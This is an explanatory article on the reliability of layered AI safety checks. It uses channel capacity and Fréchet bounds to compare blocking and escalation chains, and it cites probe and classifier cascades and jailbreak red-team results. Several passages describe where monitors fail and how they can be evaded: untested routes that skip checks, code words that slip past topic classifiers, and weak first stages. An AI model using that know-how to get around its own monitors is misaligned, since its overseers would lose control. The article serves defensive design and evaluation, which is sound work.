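# Is a chain of AI safety checks only as strong as its weakest stage? The bottleneck principle and correlated failures

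## What does the bottleneck principle say, and what is a chain of AI checks?

Under the bottleneck principle, a series of connected parts can carry no more than the part with the lowest rate. Engineers apply the principle to computer systems and data networks, and information theory has an exact version for noisy communication links. Companies that run AI systems also connect safety checks in series, placing several between a user and a model, or between a model and the tools it operates. Whether such a chain is only as strong as its weakest check depends on how the checks combine.

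If three network links in a row are rated at 100, 20 and 50 megabits per second, data sent through all three arrives at no more than 20 megabits per second, because everything has to cross the middle link. The actual rate will be lower if other traffic uses that link or the sender has little to send, but the bottleneck principle does not predict how much lower. Replacing the 100-megabit link with a faster one does not change the limit. Replacing the 20-megabit link with a 60-megabit one raises the limit to 50, because the third link is then the slowest.

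### Noisy links in series

Real links also make errors, and then the number of symbols sent per second overstates how much information gets across. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) deals with this problem and measures information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A channel is whatever carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, and is described mathematically by the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the maximum rate at which it can carry information. Shannon proved that a sender with a suitable code can transmit at any rate up to capacity with as few errors as desired, and that above capacity some uncertainty about the message always remains.

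One of Shannon's examples shows why errors cost more than one might think. A channel carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The obvious guess is that 990 bits per second get through. The right figure is 919, because the receiver does not know which symbols are the wrong ones. The extreme case makes the reasoning plain: if the noise is so heavy that half the symbols arrive wrong, the other half are right by luck alone, and the receiver would do as well by flipping a coin. For a channel that flips each bit with probability $p$, the capacity per bit sent is

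$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Now put two channels in series, so that the output of the first is the input of the second. The capacity of the combination satisfies

$$C_{\text{series}} \le \min\{C_1, C_2\}.$$

EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, sets the proof as a course exercise for any two channels without memory, meaning channels in which the noise on each symbol is independent of the noise on earlier ones. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, the fact that no processing of a received signal can add information about the original message. *Tema con variazioni*, by Kretschmann and Werner, gives the corresponding statement for quantum channels under the name "bottleneck inequality", which also suits the classical result.

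The sign in the formula is "at most", and the gap can be large. Suppose each of two links flips 10% of the bits that enter it. Each has a capacity of 0.531 bits per bit sent, so the smaller of the two capacities is also 0.531. But a bit comes out wrong if exactly one of the links flips it (two flips cancel), and Ben-Gurion University's *Solutions to Homework Set #3* give the combined flip rate as

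$$\lambda_1(1-\lambda_2) + (1-\lambda_1)\lambda_2 = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

The joined links flip 18% of their bits, so their capacity is 0.320, about three-fifths of the 0.531 that the minimum rule allows. After $k$ identical links the flip rate is $\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2p)^k\right)$, which approaches one half as $k$ grows, so three of these links have a capacity of 0.198 and ten have 0.008. The minimum rule still gives 0.531 for ten links, which is more than sixty times too high.

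A device between the links can recover the loss by decoding the message, which corrects the first link's errors, and encoding it again for the second. The capacity of the pair is then exactly $\min\{C_1, C_2\}$, as the Ben-Gurion solutions go on to show. But Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007), in *On Capacity of Line Networks*, point out that full decoding requires heavy computation and causes long delays at every intermediate device. They also show that if those devices can only process blocks of a fixed length, the achievable rate on an endless line of bit-flipping links falls to zero, however the devices process their blocks. The block length has to grow with the logarithm of the number of links to keep the rate above zero.

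So the minimum is the true limit only for a line with good error correction at every joint. The sender must also cooperate by adding redundancy to the message, which the devices along the way use to correct errors. People who send harmful requests to an AI system don't add redundancy to help its safety checks.

### A chain of AI checks

A chain of AI safety checks is a series of stages that a request goes through before an AI assistant answers it. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. First, a rule filter compares the request's wording with a list of text patterns. Then a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. After that, a model judge, a large language model instructed to assess the request, returns a verdict. Sometimes a human reviewer makes the final decision.

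The same line-up guards AI agents, which use tools to act as well as talk. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a rule layer, one or more model judges and sometimes a human examine an action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. In Yang's test setup, the rule layer has 174 patterns, and the rules and judges each return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review.

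A stage can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, or one minus the miss rate. If the classifier flags 850 of 1,000 harmful requests, its recall is 85% and its miss rate is 15%. If it also flags 200 of 10,000 harmless requests, its false alarm rate is 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a stage, because one that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

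Researchers also have to decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges output "review", meaning that a human should look, on 47 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Those 47 are catches if a competent reviewer then checks them, but without a reviewer the judge has not stopped them. Yang scored the data both ways, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on the choice. All five favoured the judge that deferred when deferrals counted as catches.

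### Three ways to combine the stages

In a **blocking chain**, any stage can stop an item, so harm gets through only if every stage misses it. However, a single mistaken stage can also stop a harmless item. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured both effects in a system that can block either a request or the model's answer. The output check reduced the number of harmful prompts that received an answer from 47 to 40 out of 720. It blocked 13 answers that no other stage would have stopped, but a review found only seven of them harmful.

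In an **escalation chain**, each stage after the first examines only what the previous one flagged, and the chain stops an item only if every stage flags it. In the running case, the classifier would pass the requests it flagged to the judge, the judge would pass the ones it also flagged to the human, and a request that any of them cleared would go through. People usually build chains this way to reduce costs. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that public health programmes test for HIV in the same way. A sensitive first test picks out everyone who might be infected, and only those people take the second, more specific test, which can therefore be slower and more expensive.

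The same two stages give different results under the two rules. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, the classifier would flag 85 and the judge would flag 90 if it read them all. Suppose also that both would flag 80 of the requests, only the classifier would flag 5, only the judge would flag 10, and neither would flag the remaining 5. The two stages then stop 95 requests as a blocking chain and 80 as an escalation chain. Whatever the overlap, the blocking chain would stop at least the 90 that the judge flags, and the escalation chain would stop at most the 85 that the classifier flags.

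The term "in series" is ambiguous because it can describe either how the stages are connected or how their results are combined into a verdict. Medical statisticians usually mean the second. In *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults*, a "serial" combination is positive only when all tests are positive, and a "parallel" one is positive when any test is. Four tests combined in parallel caught 99.55% of cases, but had the lowest specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) of any parallel combination. In series, the same four had the highest specificity, 94.07%, but low sensitivity, the medical word for recall. By this usage, a blocking chain is "parallel" even when a request goes through its stages one after another. Usage also varies within medicine. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* applies the all-must-be-positive rule to tests it calls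 parallel. "Blocking" and "escalation" are clearer terms because they describe what happens to the item.

In a **relay chain**, a later stage receives only what an earlier one passes on. For example, the human reviewer might see a two-sentence summary from the model judge instead of the user's request. A relay chain can use either verdict rule, and it is the arrangement closest to Shannon's channels. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the training of AI on human feedback as a relay chain. People's values shape their judgments, the judgments shape their feedback, and the learning system receives the feedback but has no access to the judgments behind it. In Cao's model, the information that survives cannot exceed the smaller of the two steps' capacities. Cao adds that we should not expect it to reach that limit, because the conditions that are best for one step may not be best for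 the other.

Working systems mix these types. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a three-stage pipeline called GuardChain from a pattern filter, a lightweight classifier and a neural model that needs more compute. Each stage can block a prompt, as in a blocking chain, but it can also allow the prompt or send it on to the next stage. The neural model reads only the prompts on which the classifier was unsure. When the researchers tested attacks from five sources that they had kept out of the training data, the classifier confidently judged 72% of them harmless, so those attacks never reached the neural model.

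The gateway in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which stands between a language model and its tools, follows a similar plan according to its design documents. Cheap filters are supposed to handle most traffic, and only inputs whose scores fall between two thresholds go to a heavier classifier. Under this design, a "harmless" verdict from that classifier releases an input only if further conditions hold, so a neural model cannot clear a threat by itself. The paper also gives a second account, based on the gateway's own traces, because the traces differ from the design documents. A diagram of the stages is therefore weak evidence about which kind of chain is running. One has to find out what each verdict does to the item and what the next stage receives.

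### What flows through the chain?

A network link carries one thing, and more of it is better, but the bottleneck in a chain of safety checks depends on what one counts. In a blocking chain, harmful items must get past every stage, so their bottleneck is the stage with the lowest miss rate. That is the best stage in the chain, and the designer wants a tight bottleneck there. Harmless items must get past the same stages, and their bottleneck is the stage with the most false alarms, which is a nuisance. In an escalation chain, the flag on a harmful item must survive every stage, so the bottleneck is the stage that flags the fewest harmful items.

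Evidence behaves differently again. In a relay chain, it shrinks from stage to stage, as a signal does on a noisy line. Stages that each read the original request are more like another problem in the Ben-Gurion set, in which a receiver gets two separate noisy readings of one signal. If the noise in the two readings is independent, together they carry up to twice the information of one, minus whatever information they share. A second reading can therefore add information, which a second link in a relay chain never does. Before applying the minimum to a chain of checks, then, one has to specify whether harmful items, harmless items, flags or evidence are flowing through it.

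## Is a chain of checks only as safe as its weakest stage?

If safety is measured by how many harmful items a chain stops, a blocking chain is at least as safe as its best stage, and an escalation chain is at most as safe as its weakest. Both limits follow from counting the items each stage gets wrong, and they hold whether or not the stages tend to miss the same items.

### The best-stage limit

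Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a blocking chain of three stages. On its own, the rule filter would miss 200 of them, the classifier 100 and the model judge 50. A request gets through only if all three stages miss it, so at most 50 requests, or 5%, get through. The number is lower if the filter or the classifier catches some of the 50 that the judge misses.

In general, let $M_i$ be the event that stage $i$ misses a harmful item, and let $m_i$ be its probability, which is the stage's miss rate. Whenever all the stages miss, stage $i$ misses, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second. This is true for every stage, including the one with the lowest miss rate:

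$$P(M_1 \cap M_2 \cap \dots \cap M_n) \le \min\{m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n\}.$$

This is the **best-stage limit**. Eslamimehr (2026) proves it for detectors of catastrophic misuse, using the same containment argument, in *SAGE*, a design for layered safeguards around generative AI. If the misses are independent, the chain's miss rate is the product of the stages' miss rates. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the limit.

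*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots and multiplies the layers' failure probabilities to get the probability that an attack passes all of them. If each layer misses 30% of attacks, the product is about 0.02%. From the miss rates alone, we can conclude only that at most 30% of attacks get through, because all seven layers might miss the same ones.

A weak stage does not raise the best-stage limit. If the rule filter missed 900 of the 1,000 requests instead of 200, the limit would still be 5%. Improving the filter so that it missed only 100 would not lower the limit either, though it might help in practice by catching some of the 50 that the judge misses. Halving the judge's miss rate would halve the limit, because the judge is the bottleneck, the stage that lets the fewest harmful requests through.

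### The limits in both kinds of chain

An escalation chain of the same three stages stops a request only if all of them flag it. If each stage checked every request, the filter would flag 800, the classifier 900 and the judge 950. The chain can stop only requests that the filter flags, so its recall is at most 80%, the lowest recall of any stage.

The chain's recall also has a lower limit. The three stages make 200 + 100 + 50 = 350 misses in total. In the worst case, each miss falls on a different request, so the chain loses 350 requests and stops 650. Its recall is therefore between 65% and 80%. If the stages' errors are independent, the chain's recall is the product of the three stages' recalls, 68.4%.

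These are cases of the Fréchet bounds, which carry the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big) \le P(\text{all occur}) \le \min_i p_i,$$

$$\max_i p_i \le P(\text{at least one occurs}) \le \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

The "all" line applies to misses in a blocking chain and flags in an escalation chain. The "at least one" line applies to false alarms in a blocking chain, where a single flag stops a harmless request. If the three stages have false alarm rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the blocking chain stops at least 3% of harmless requests, because the third stage alone would stop that many. It stops at most 6%, which happens if no two stages flag the same harmless request.

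| Three-stage example | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking chain, harmful requests missed | 0% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Blocking chain, harmless requests stopped | 3% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Escalation chain, harmful requests missed | 20% | 31.6% | 35% |
| Escalation chain, harmless requests stopped | 0% | 0.0006% | 1% |

A weak stage can therefore raise the false alarm rate of a blocking chain even though it does not raise the miss rate. If one stage flags 10% of harmless requests, the chain's false alarm rate is at least 10%, however few the other stages flag.

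Overlap between the stages' misses has opposite effects on the two chains. The blocking chain does worst when the misses are nested, meaning that the classifier misses everything the judge misses and the filter misses everything the classifier misses. All 50 of the judge's misses then get through. Nesting is the best case for the escalation chain, because the 350 misses fall on only 200 requests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove the two-component version of this result for AI agents that work together. When failures tend to coincide, multiplying the agents' individual probabilities understates the reliability of a pipeline in which every agent must succeed, and overstates the protection from a backup.

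The Fréchet bounds are the tightest possible from the separate rates alone, because some pattern of overlap produces each extreme. But they can be too wide to help. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, four components each succeed 75% of the time, and the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from zero to 75%. Recording which components succeed together narrows the range. On data from four-stage agent pipelines, the researchers could guarantee a success rate of only 24.6% from the stages' individual and pairwise results. Adding the results for groups of three raised the guaranteed rate to 41.2%.

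Another way to narrow the range is to measure each stage only on the items that reach it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through the example of a caregiver robot with three safety layers that must all hold. Taken separately, they hold with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. From those figures alone, the probability that all three hold is at least 77.0%, and multiplying them, which assumes independence, gives 78.7%. Suppose the second layer holds in 94% of the cases where the first does, and the third in 96% of the cases where both of the others do. The probability that all three hold is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%, with no assumption about independence. Testers of an escalation chain can do the same calculation if they score each stage on the harmful items that the earlier stages forwarded.

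### Where the weakest-link saying is right

A metal chain is only as strong as its weakest link because the same load pulls on every link and the weakest breaks first. According to *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977), reliability engineers once liked to use this example to explain their subject, and concluded that it made little sense to make a few links much stronger than the rest. They tended to apply the same reasoning to complex electronic systems, treating components as links.

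Components that fail by chance behave differently, because a strong one will sometimes fail while a weaker one survives. The German V-1 missile of the Second World War is the standard example. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, report that the first ten missiles all failed, either exploding on the launch pad or coming down too early in the English Channel, in spite of attempts to provide high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician whom the team consulted, derived the product law: if a system works only when every component works, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. (A reliability handbook from the US Department of Defense instead credits Eric Pieruschka with the theory behind the team's model.)

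A textbook passage reposted by Technocrazed, which relies on an account by Bazovsky, describes the designers' earlier mistake. They started from the correct principle that a system can be no more reliable than its least reliable component, and then assumed it would be exactly that reliable. The story is second-hand, but the error is easy to make and can be large. A system of 100 components, each 99% reliable, is at most 99% reliable by the weakest-link rule, but about 37% reliable if the components fail independently.

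The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that does a job in steps. Suppose an agent must take ten actions to move a company's customer records, each action is safe with probability 99%, and one unsafe action spoils the job. The whole job is safe about 90% of the time if the steps are independent, and between 90% and 99% of the time however they are correlated (the Fréchet bounds). If ten blocking checks each catch 99% of harmful items, however, at most 1% of those items get past all ten. People call both arrangements a chain of ten, but the job is safe only when every step is safe, while a harmful item is blocked if any one check catches it.

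Engineers call the two cases series and parallel systems. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, defines a series system as one that fails when its first component fails, and a parallel system as one that can survive one or more component failures. By these definitions, as in the medical usage, a blocking chain is a parallel system for stopping harm. It is a series system for letting harmless requests through, because one false alarm stops them. An escalation chain is a series system for stopping harm.

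NIST also describes systems that need at least $r$ of their $n$ components to work. A majority vote among three checks is one such system, and the best-stage limit does not apply to it. The vote misses a harmful request when at least two checks miss it, and at least one of those must be the classifier or the judge. With the miss rates from the earlier example, the vote can therefore miss up to 10% + 5% = 15% of harmful requests, three times as many as the judge alone. If the misses are independent, it misses 3.3%, which is better than the judge alone but much worse than the blocking chain's 0.1%.

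Economists call the two extremes "weakest link" and "best shot". In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) illustrates the first with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and the second with a set of walls of which only the highest matters. He builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 study of how the two cases affect people's contributions to a shared good. An escalation chain resembles the single wall, and a blocking chain resembles the set of walls.

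The comparison with walls is exact only if attackers differ in nothing but how high they can climb. In that case, anyone who gets over the highest wall can get over the others, so the lower walls add nothing. This is the nested case, in which a blocking chain misses as much as its best stage does. But harmful requests vary in more than one way. A list of patterns might catch a code word that a model judge misses, while the judge catches a paraphrase that matches no pattern. To the extent that this happens, the weaker stages block requests that the strongest stage would have let through.

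Varian is mainly interested in who will contribute to the walls. In his model, a best-shot system ends up with one contributor, the person with the most to gain relative to the effort required, and everyone else relies on that person. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by making more effort than the least willing contributor. If separate teams maintained the stages of a blocking chain, the model would predict that one team's excellent stage gives the other teams less reason to maintain theirs. The chain would still be at least as safe as its best stage, but it would lose the extra protection from the other stages.

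### Routes around the checks

The proof of the best-stage limit assumes that every harmful item meets every stage. In network theory, this makes each stage of a blocking chain a cut, which is a set of links that every path from the source to the destination must cross. The flow through a network cannot exceed the capacity of any cut, so the tightest stage sets the limit. If items can go around a stage, it is no longer a cut, and its capacity alone no longer limits the flow.

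Suppose that a share $b$ of harmful requests avoids all the stages, and the chain misses a share $m$ of the rest. The total share that gets through is

$$b + (1-b)\,m.$$

If 2% of harmful requests come in through a forgotten interface with no checks, the three-stage system lets through between 2% and 6.9% of all harmful requests. Even if the misses are independent and the chain itself lets through only 0.1%, the total is 2.1%. Almost all of that comes through the forgotten interface, so improving the stages can hardly reduce it.

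A route may also skip only some stages. Suppose requests typed into a chat window go through all three stages, requests sent by other software skip the judge, and text inside uploaded files skips every stage. If each stage has the same miss rate on every route that includes it, the upper limits on the routes' overall miss rates are 5%, 10% and 100%, respectively. An attacker who can choose a route will upload a file. The weakest-link saying therefore applies to routes, because the system is only as safe as its least safe route, even though each route is at least as safe as its best check.

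Finding the routes means listing everything the system can do. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calls for an inventory of the actions the system can cause, with every limit enforced by a mechanism that does not depend on the model's output. One example is a server-side check that rejects refunds above a set amount, whatever the model writes. That check is a cut for refunds if every refund goes through the server. If the agent could also issue store credit through another system, a customer could get the same amount that way, bypassing the check.

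Srivastava also distinguishes harm caused by technical failure from harm caused by misuse or by the system working as its designers intended. The last two can bypass a check for technical failures, so that check is not a cut for them. When harm can arise by several pathways, the "at least one" bounds apply, and the total probability of harm lies between the probability of the most likely pathway and the sum of the probabilities of all the pathways.

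Designers can sometimes prove that no other route exists. Eslamimehr's design includes an "authorization cut", which prevents a classifier or monitor from disclosing a case to outsiders without separate authorisation. No state that such a component can reach leads to an authorised state. Eslamimehr verified this with a model checker, a program that examines the possible states of a simplified model of the system. The guarantee extends to the running system only if that system has no transitions between states that the model lacks.

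### When tested rates give a valid limit

The best-stage limit always holds for the miss rates that the stages have in use, provided that every item meets every stage. What a company has is miss rates from a test. Those rates give a valid limit in use if three conditions hold:

- the inputs resemble the test inputs;
- the stages work as they did in the test;
- no stage changes how another stage behaves.

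Sampling error is a separate problem, which larger tests reduce. If a judge misses 5 of 100 test items, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3% (95% confidence interval). With 50 misses in 1,000 items, the interval is 3.7% to 6.5%. Choosing the lowest of several measured rates makes the estimate somewhat optimistic, because the best-scoring stage may have been partly lucky.

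A larger test does not give a better estimate of the miss rate in use if its inputs differ from those the system actually receives. A miss rate is an average over different kinds of input, so it changes with the mix. Suppose the judge misses 2% of plainly worded harmful requests and 32% of disguised ones. On a test set with nine plain requests for every disguised one, its miss rate is 5%. If half of the harmful requests in use are disguised, the same judge has a miss rate of 17%. Yang observed a much larger difference between test collections. The rule layer missed 6.1% of the actions it should have stopped in one collection and 52.9% in another, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity and databases. No attacker was adapting to the rules in either case.

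Stages can also change without anyone intending it. Yang requested one model for a judge and found that a different version had answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had served each call. A tested rate may also no longer apply after a threshold or prompt changes, or when a human reviewer has half as long per case. Srivastava proposes attaching each piece of test evidence to a particular configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested this in practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues are stricter, limiting their guarantees to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test.

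The third condition differs from independence, which the best-stage limit does not need. If the classifier and the judge tend to miss the same requests, the judge still misses only 50 in 1,000, and the limit holds. But if one stage influences another, its miss rate can change. Suppose engineers show the judge the classifier's verdict, and the judge becomes more lenient towards requests that the classifier has cleared. The judge's miss rate might rise from 5% to 25%. The classifier, at 10%, is now the best stage, and the chain could let through up to 100 of the 1,000 requests, twice as many as the judge missed when it worked alone. A test of the judge by itself would still show 5%, so testers have to measure its miss rate with the other stages running.

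## Why does the weakest stage set the limit when checks escalate?

An escalation chain stops an item only if every stage flags it, so adding a stage without changing the other stages' settings can reduce the number of harmful items stopped but cannot increase it. Companies still build these chains because they are cheap to run and refuse few harmless requests.

### Why companies escalate

The most accurate automatic checks are often large language models, which are expensive to run on every request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking all of a model's traffic with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. They developed a cheaper check for Google's Gemini models, called a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing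 text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In their tests, probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language model classifiers.

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per item, the second costs $c_2$, and the first forwards a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

When the first stage is a probe, $c_1$ is close to zero, so forwarding 5% of the traffic saves about 95% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

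Escalation also reduces false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives a million harmless requests a day and a classifier flags 2% of them. If every flag led to a refusal, the assistant would refuse 20,000 requests. If the classifier instead sent the flagged requests to a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of them, the assistant would refuse only 1,000. The designer can also make the classifier more sensitive, because a flag now leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

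Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm lowers recall. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two checks on requests that combine a picture with a question: a probe on a small model, and a separate pass in which the same model assessed the request against a safety policy. On one benchmark, the probe caught 34.9% of unsafe requests and the separate pass caught 10.1%. When an alarm required both, false alarms fell to zero, but recall fell to 4.2%. On another benchmark, the checks had recalls of 40.3% and 26.0% separately, and 16.9% when both had to agree. Changed thresholds may explain part of the drop. On the first benchmark, a rule that required only one of the checks to flag a request caught 20.6%, fewer than the probe alone, which is impossible unless the thresholds changed.

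### What the first stage drops

If the classifier forwards 850 of 1,000 harmful requests and the judge flags 90% of those, the chain stops 765. A judge that flagged 99% would raise the total to about 842, and a perfect judge would raise it to 850. The other 150 go straight to the model, so improving the judge cannot stop them.

A weak judge also limits the chain, but its mistakes are easier to find because an auditor can reread the 850 requests it received. The classifier's 150 misses are mixed in with all the ordinary requests it cleared, which might number in the millions.

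Forwarding more traffic raises the first stage's recall but reduces the saving. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in detecting cookie notices and other pop-ups in screenshots of web pages, a task unrelated to safety. A detector that took little compute chose which pages to send to a more accurate model. Forwarding 88.6% of the pages kept 95.0% of those with pop-ups, while forwarding 46.7% kept only 69.0%. Saving about half of the accurate model's work therefore meant missing nearly a third of the pages with pop-ups. The researchers recommend running the accurate model on every page and using the two-stage chain only when traffic peaks. Their detector was poor at ranking pages, and a better one would miss fewer pop-ups for the same saving.

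### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It is meant to stop people from using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version had two classifiers that each read the request and the model's answer together. The smaller one checked every exchange and forwarded about 10% to the larger one, which used about three times as much compute per exchange. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran about ten times as often.

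The production version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe scores the answer as the model writes it and forwards the exchange to the larger classifier if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the forwarded exchanges.

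This is not a strict escalation chain, because the classifier's verdict does not settle the matter. For a forwarded exchange, the system takes a weighted average of both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful, so zero means even odds. Suppose that the probe forwards anything above −1 and the system refuses anything with a final score above 0. (Both thresholds are invented.) Three harmful exchanges might then go as follows:

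| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | refused, although the classifier alone would allow it |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.53 | refused, although the probe alone would allow it |
| −1.5 | would be 10 | none | allowed, because the classifier never runs |

With averaging, the system can stop a harmful exchange that the classifier alone would miss, so the classifier's recall no longer strictly caps the system's recall. The probe's recall still does, measured as the share of harmful exchanges it forwards. That share is higher than the share the probe would flag if it had to refuse exchanges by itself at an acceptable false alarm rate.

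Kramár and colleagues remove the same ceiling with two thresholds. Their cascade classifies a request as harmful if the probe's score is above the upper threshold and as harmless if it is below the lower one, and sends only the requests in between to a language model. The probe can therefore flag a harmful request on its own, but the language model never sees a harmful request that the probe scores below the lower threshold. When the cascade sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either check alone, though the error bars were wide.

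Averaging helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared their checks on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The probe and a classifier ranked the exchanges by suspicion less similarly than two classifiers did, as measured by Spearman rank correlation, so the probe seems to pick up signals that the classifiers miss. Averaging the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier. In a strict escalation chain, this difference between the checks would be a drawback, because each would drop items that the other flags.

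Paid testers found one serious jailbreak of the production system in about 198,000 attempts. The researchers called a jailbreak serious if it answered at least six of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers had found two such jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts on a single classifier that read every exchange. The counts are too small to show which system is safer, but they don't suggest that the probe misses a large share of attacks.

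### OpenAI's topic classifiers and monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of checks. The first tier determines whether content concerns one of two sensitive areas, cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to assign a response to a threat category and block it if the risk is high. The two larger GPT-5.6 models have two kinds of topic classifier, one of which works on activations, and a flag from any classifier is enough to escalate the content.

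The first tier therefore combines its classifiers as a blocking chain does, inside a larger escalation chain. Suppose one topic classifier would flag 90 of 100 harmful messages, another would flag 88, and 96 would be flagged by at least one of them. The first tier's ceiling is then 96, higher than either classifier's alone. If the reasoner would flag only 85 of the 100, the ceiling for the whole chain is 85, and adding a third topic classifier would not raise it.

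Recognising a topic is usually easier than recognising harm, because the classifier does not have to distinguish questions about vaccines from questions about weapons. Designers can therefore tune the first tier for very high recall and leave the harmless biology questions to the reasoner. The first tier is most likely to miss a harmful message when it does not look like biology, for example because the user has replaced organism names with code words.

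For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall only for the two tiers together. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate figures for an earlier, biology-only version of the design. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0%, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. The reasoning monitor in the second tier had a recall of 83.8%, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the recall of the chain, because OpenAI tested the classifier on telling biology from other subjects and the monitor on telling dangerous biology from the rest. The monitor's test also used deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks an earlier monitor had missed. The figures suggest that the monitor was the weaker tier, but only a test of both tiers on the same harmful messages could confirm it.

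OpenAI also writes that anyone seeking hazardous content would have to bypass the model's own refusals and "all layers of system protection". This overstates the protection from the two monitoring tiers. Content that the topic classifier does not recognise as biology never reaches the monitor, so evading the classifier is enough to get past both. However, the system scans the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer, so the classifier has several chances to recognise the topic.

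### How much a weak first stage loses

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured the loss by changing the first stage of a cascade and keeping the second. The cascades look for attacks among requests to websites. The first stage ranked the requests and forwarded the most suspicious 20% to the second stage, Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. To imitate a new kind of attack, the researchers trained and adjusted the first stage on data without path traversal attacks, in which a request tries to reach files outside a website's public folders.

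Jev caught 99% of the traversal attacks without a first stage, 79% behind ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other kinds of attack, and 19% behind a simpler model based on short strings of characters. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted Jev's threshold so that about 5% of harmless traffic was flagged in each case. "Caught" means only that the request would go on to a closer examination by a person or a slower model, which might still miss the attack. Jev's score may also overstate its ability, because these attacks are public and could be in its training data, which its developer does not disclose.

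Tests on familiar attacks would not have revealed the problem. On its own, ModernBERT flagged 99.8% of the traversal attacks when its training data included that family, and 55.4% of the same attacks when it did not. The detection rate also varied by chance, from 50% to 81% across ten training runs on the same data with traversal left out.

Hand-written rules did much better as a first stage, and the cascade then caught 97% of the traversal attacks. But on 423 exploits for recently discovered weaknesses, the same cascade caught 73%, against 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on attacks that get around a login, catching 29%. Many of these look like ordinary requests, and the rules gave 80% of them a suspicion score of zero. The recall lost by adding the same first stage can therefore range from almost none to most of it, depending on the kind of attack.

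GuardChain, the three-stage pipeline described earlier, forwards a prompt only when its middle classifier is unsure, meaning that it scores the prompt between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. This saves money on clear cases, but an unfamiliar attack can look like a clear case. The classifier relies on words and phrases from its training data, so it gives confidently low scores to attacks that contain few of them.

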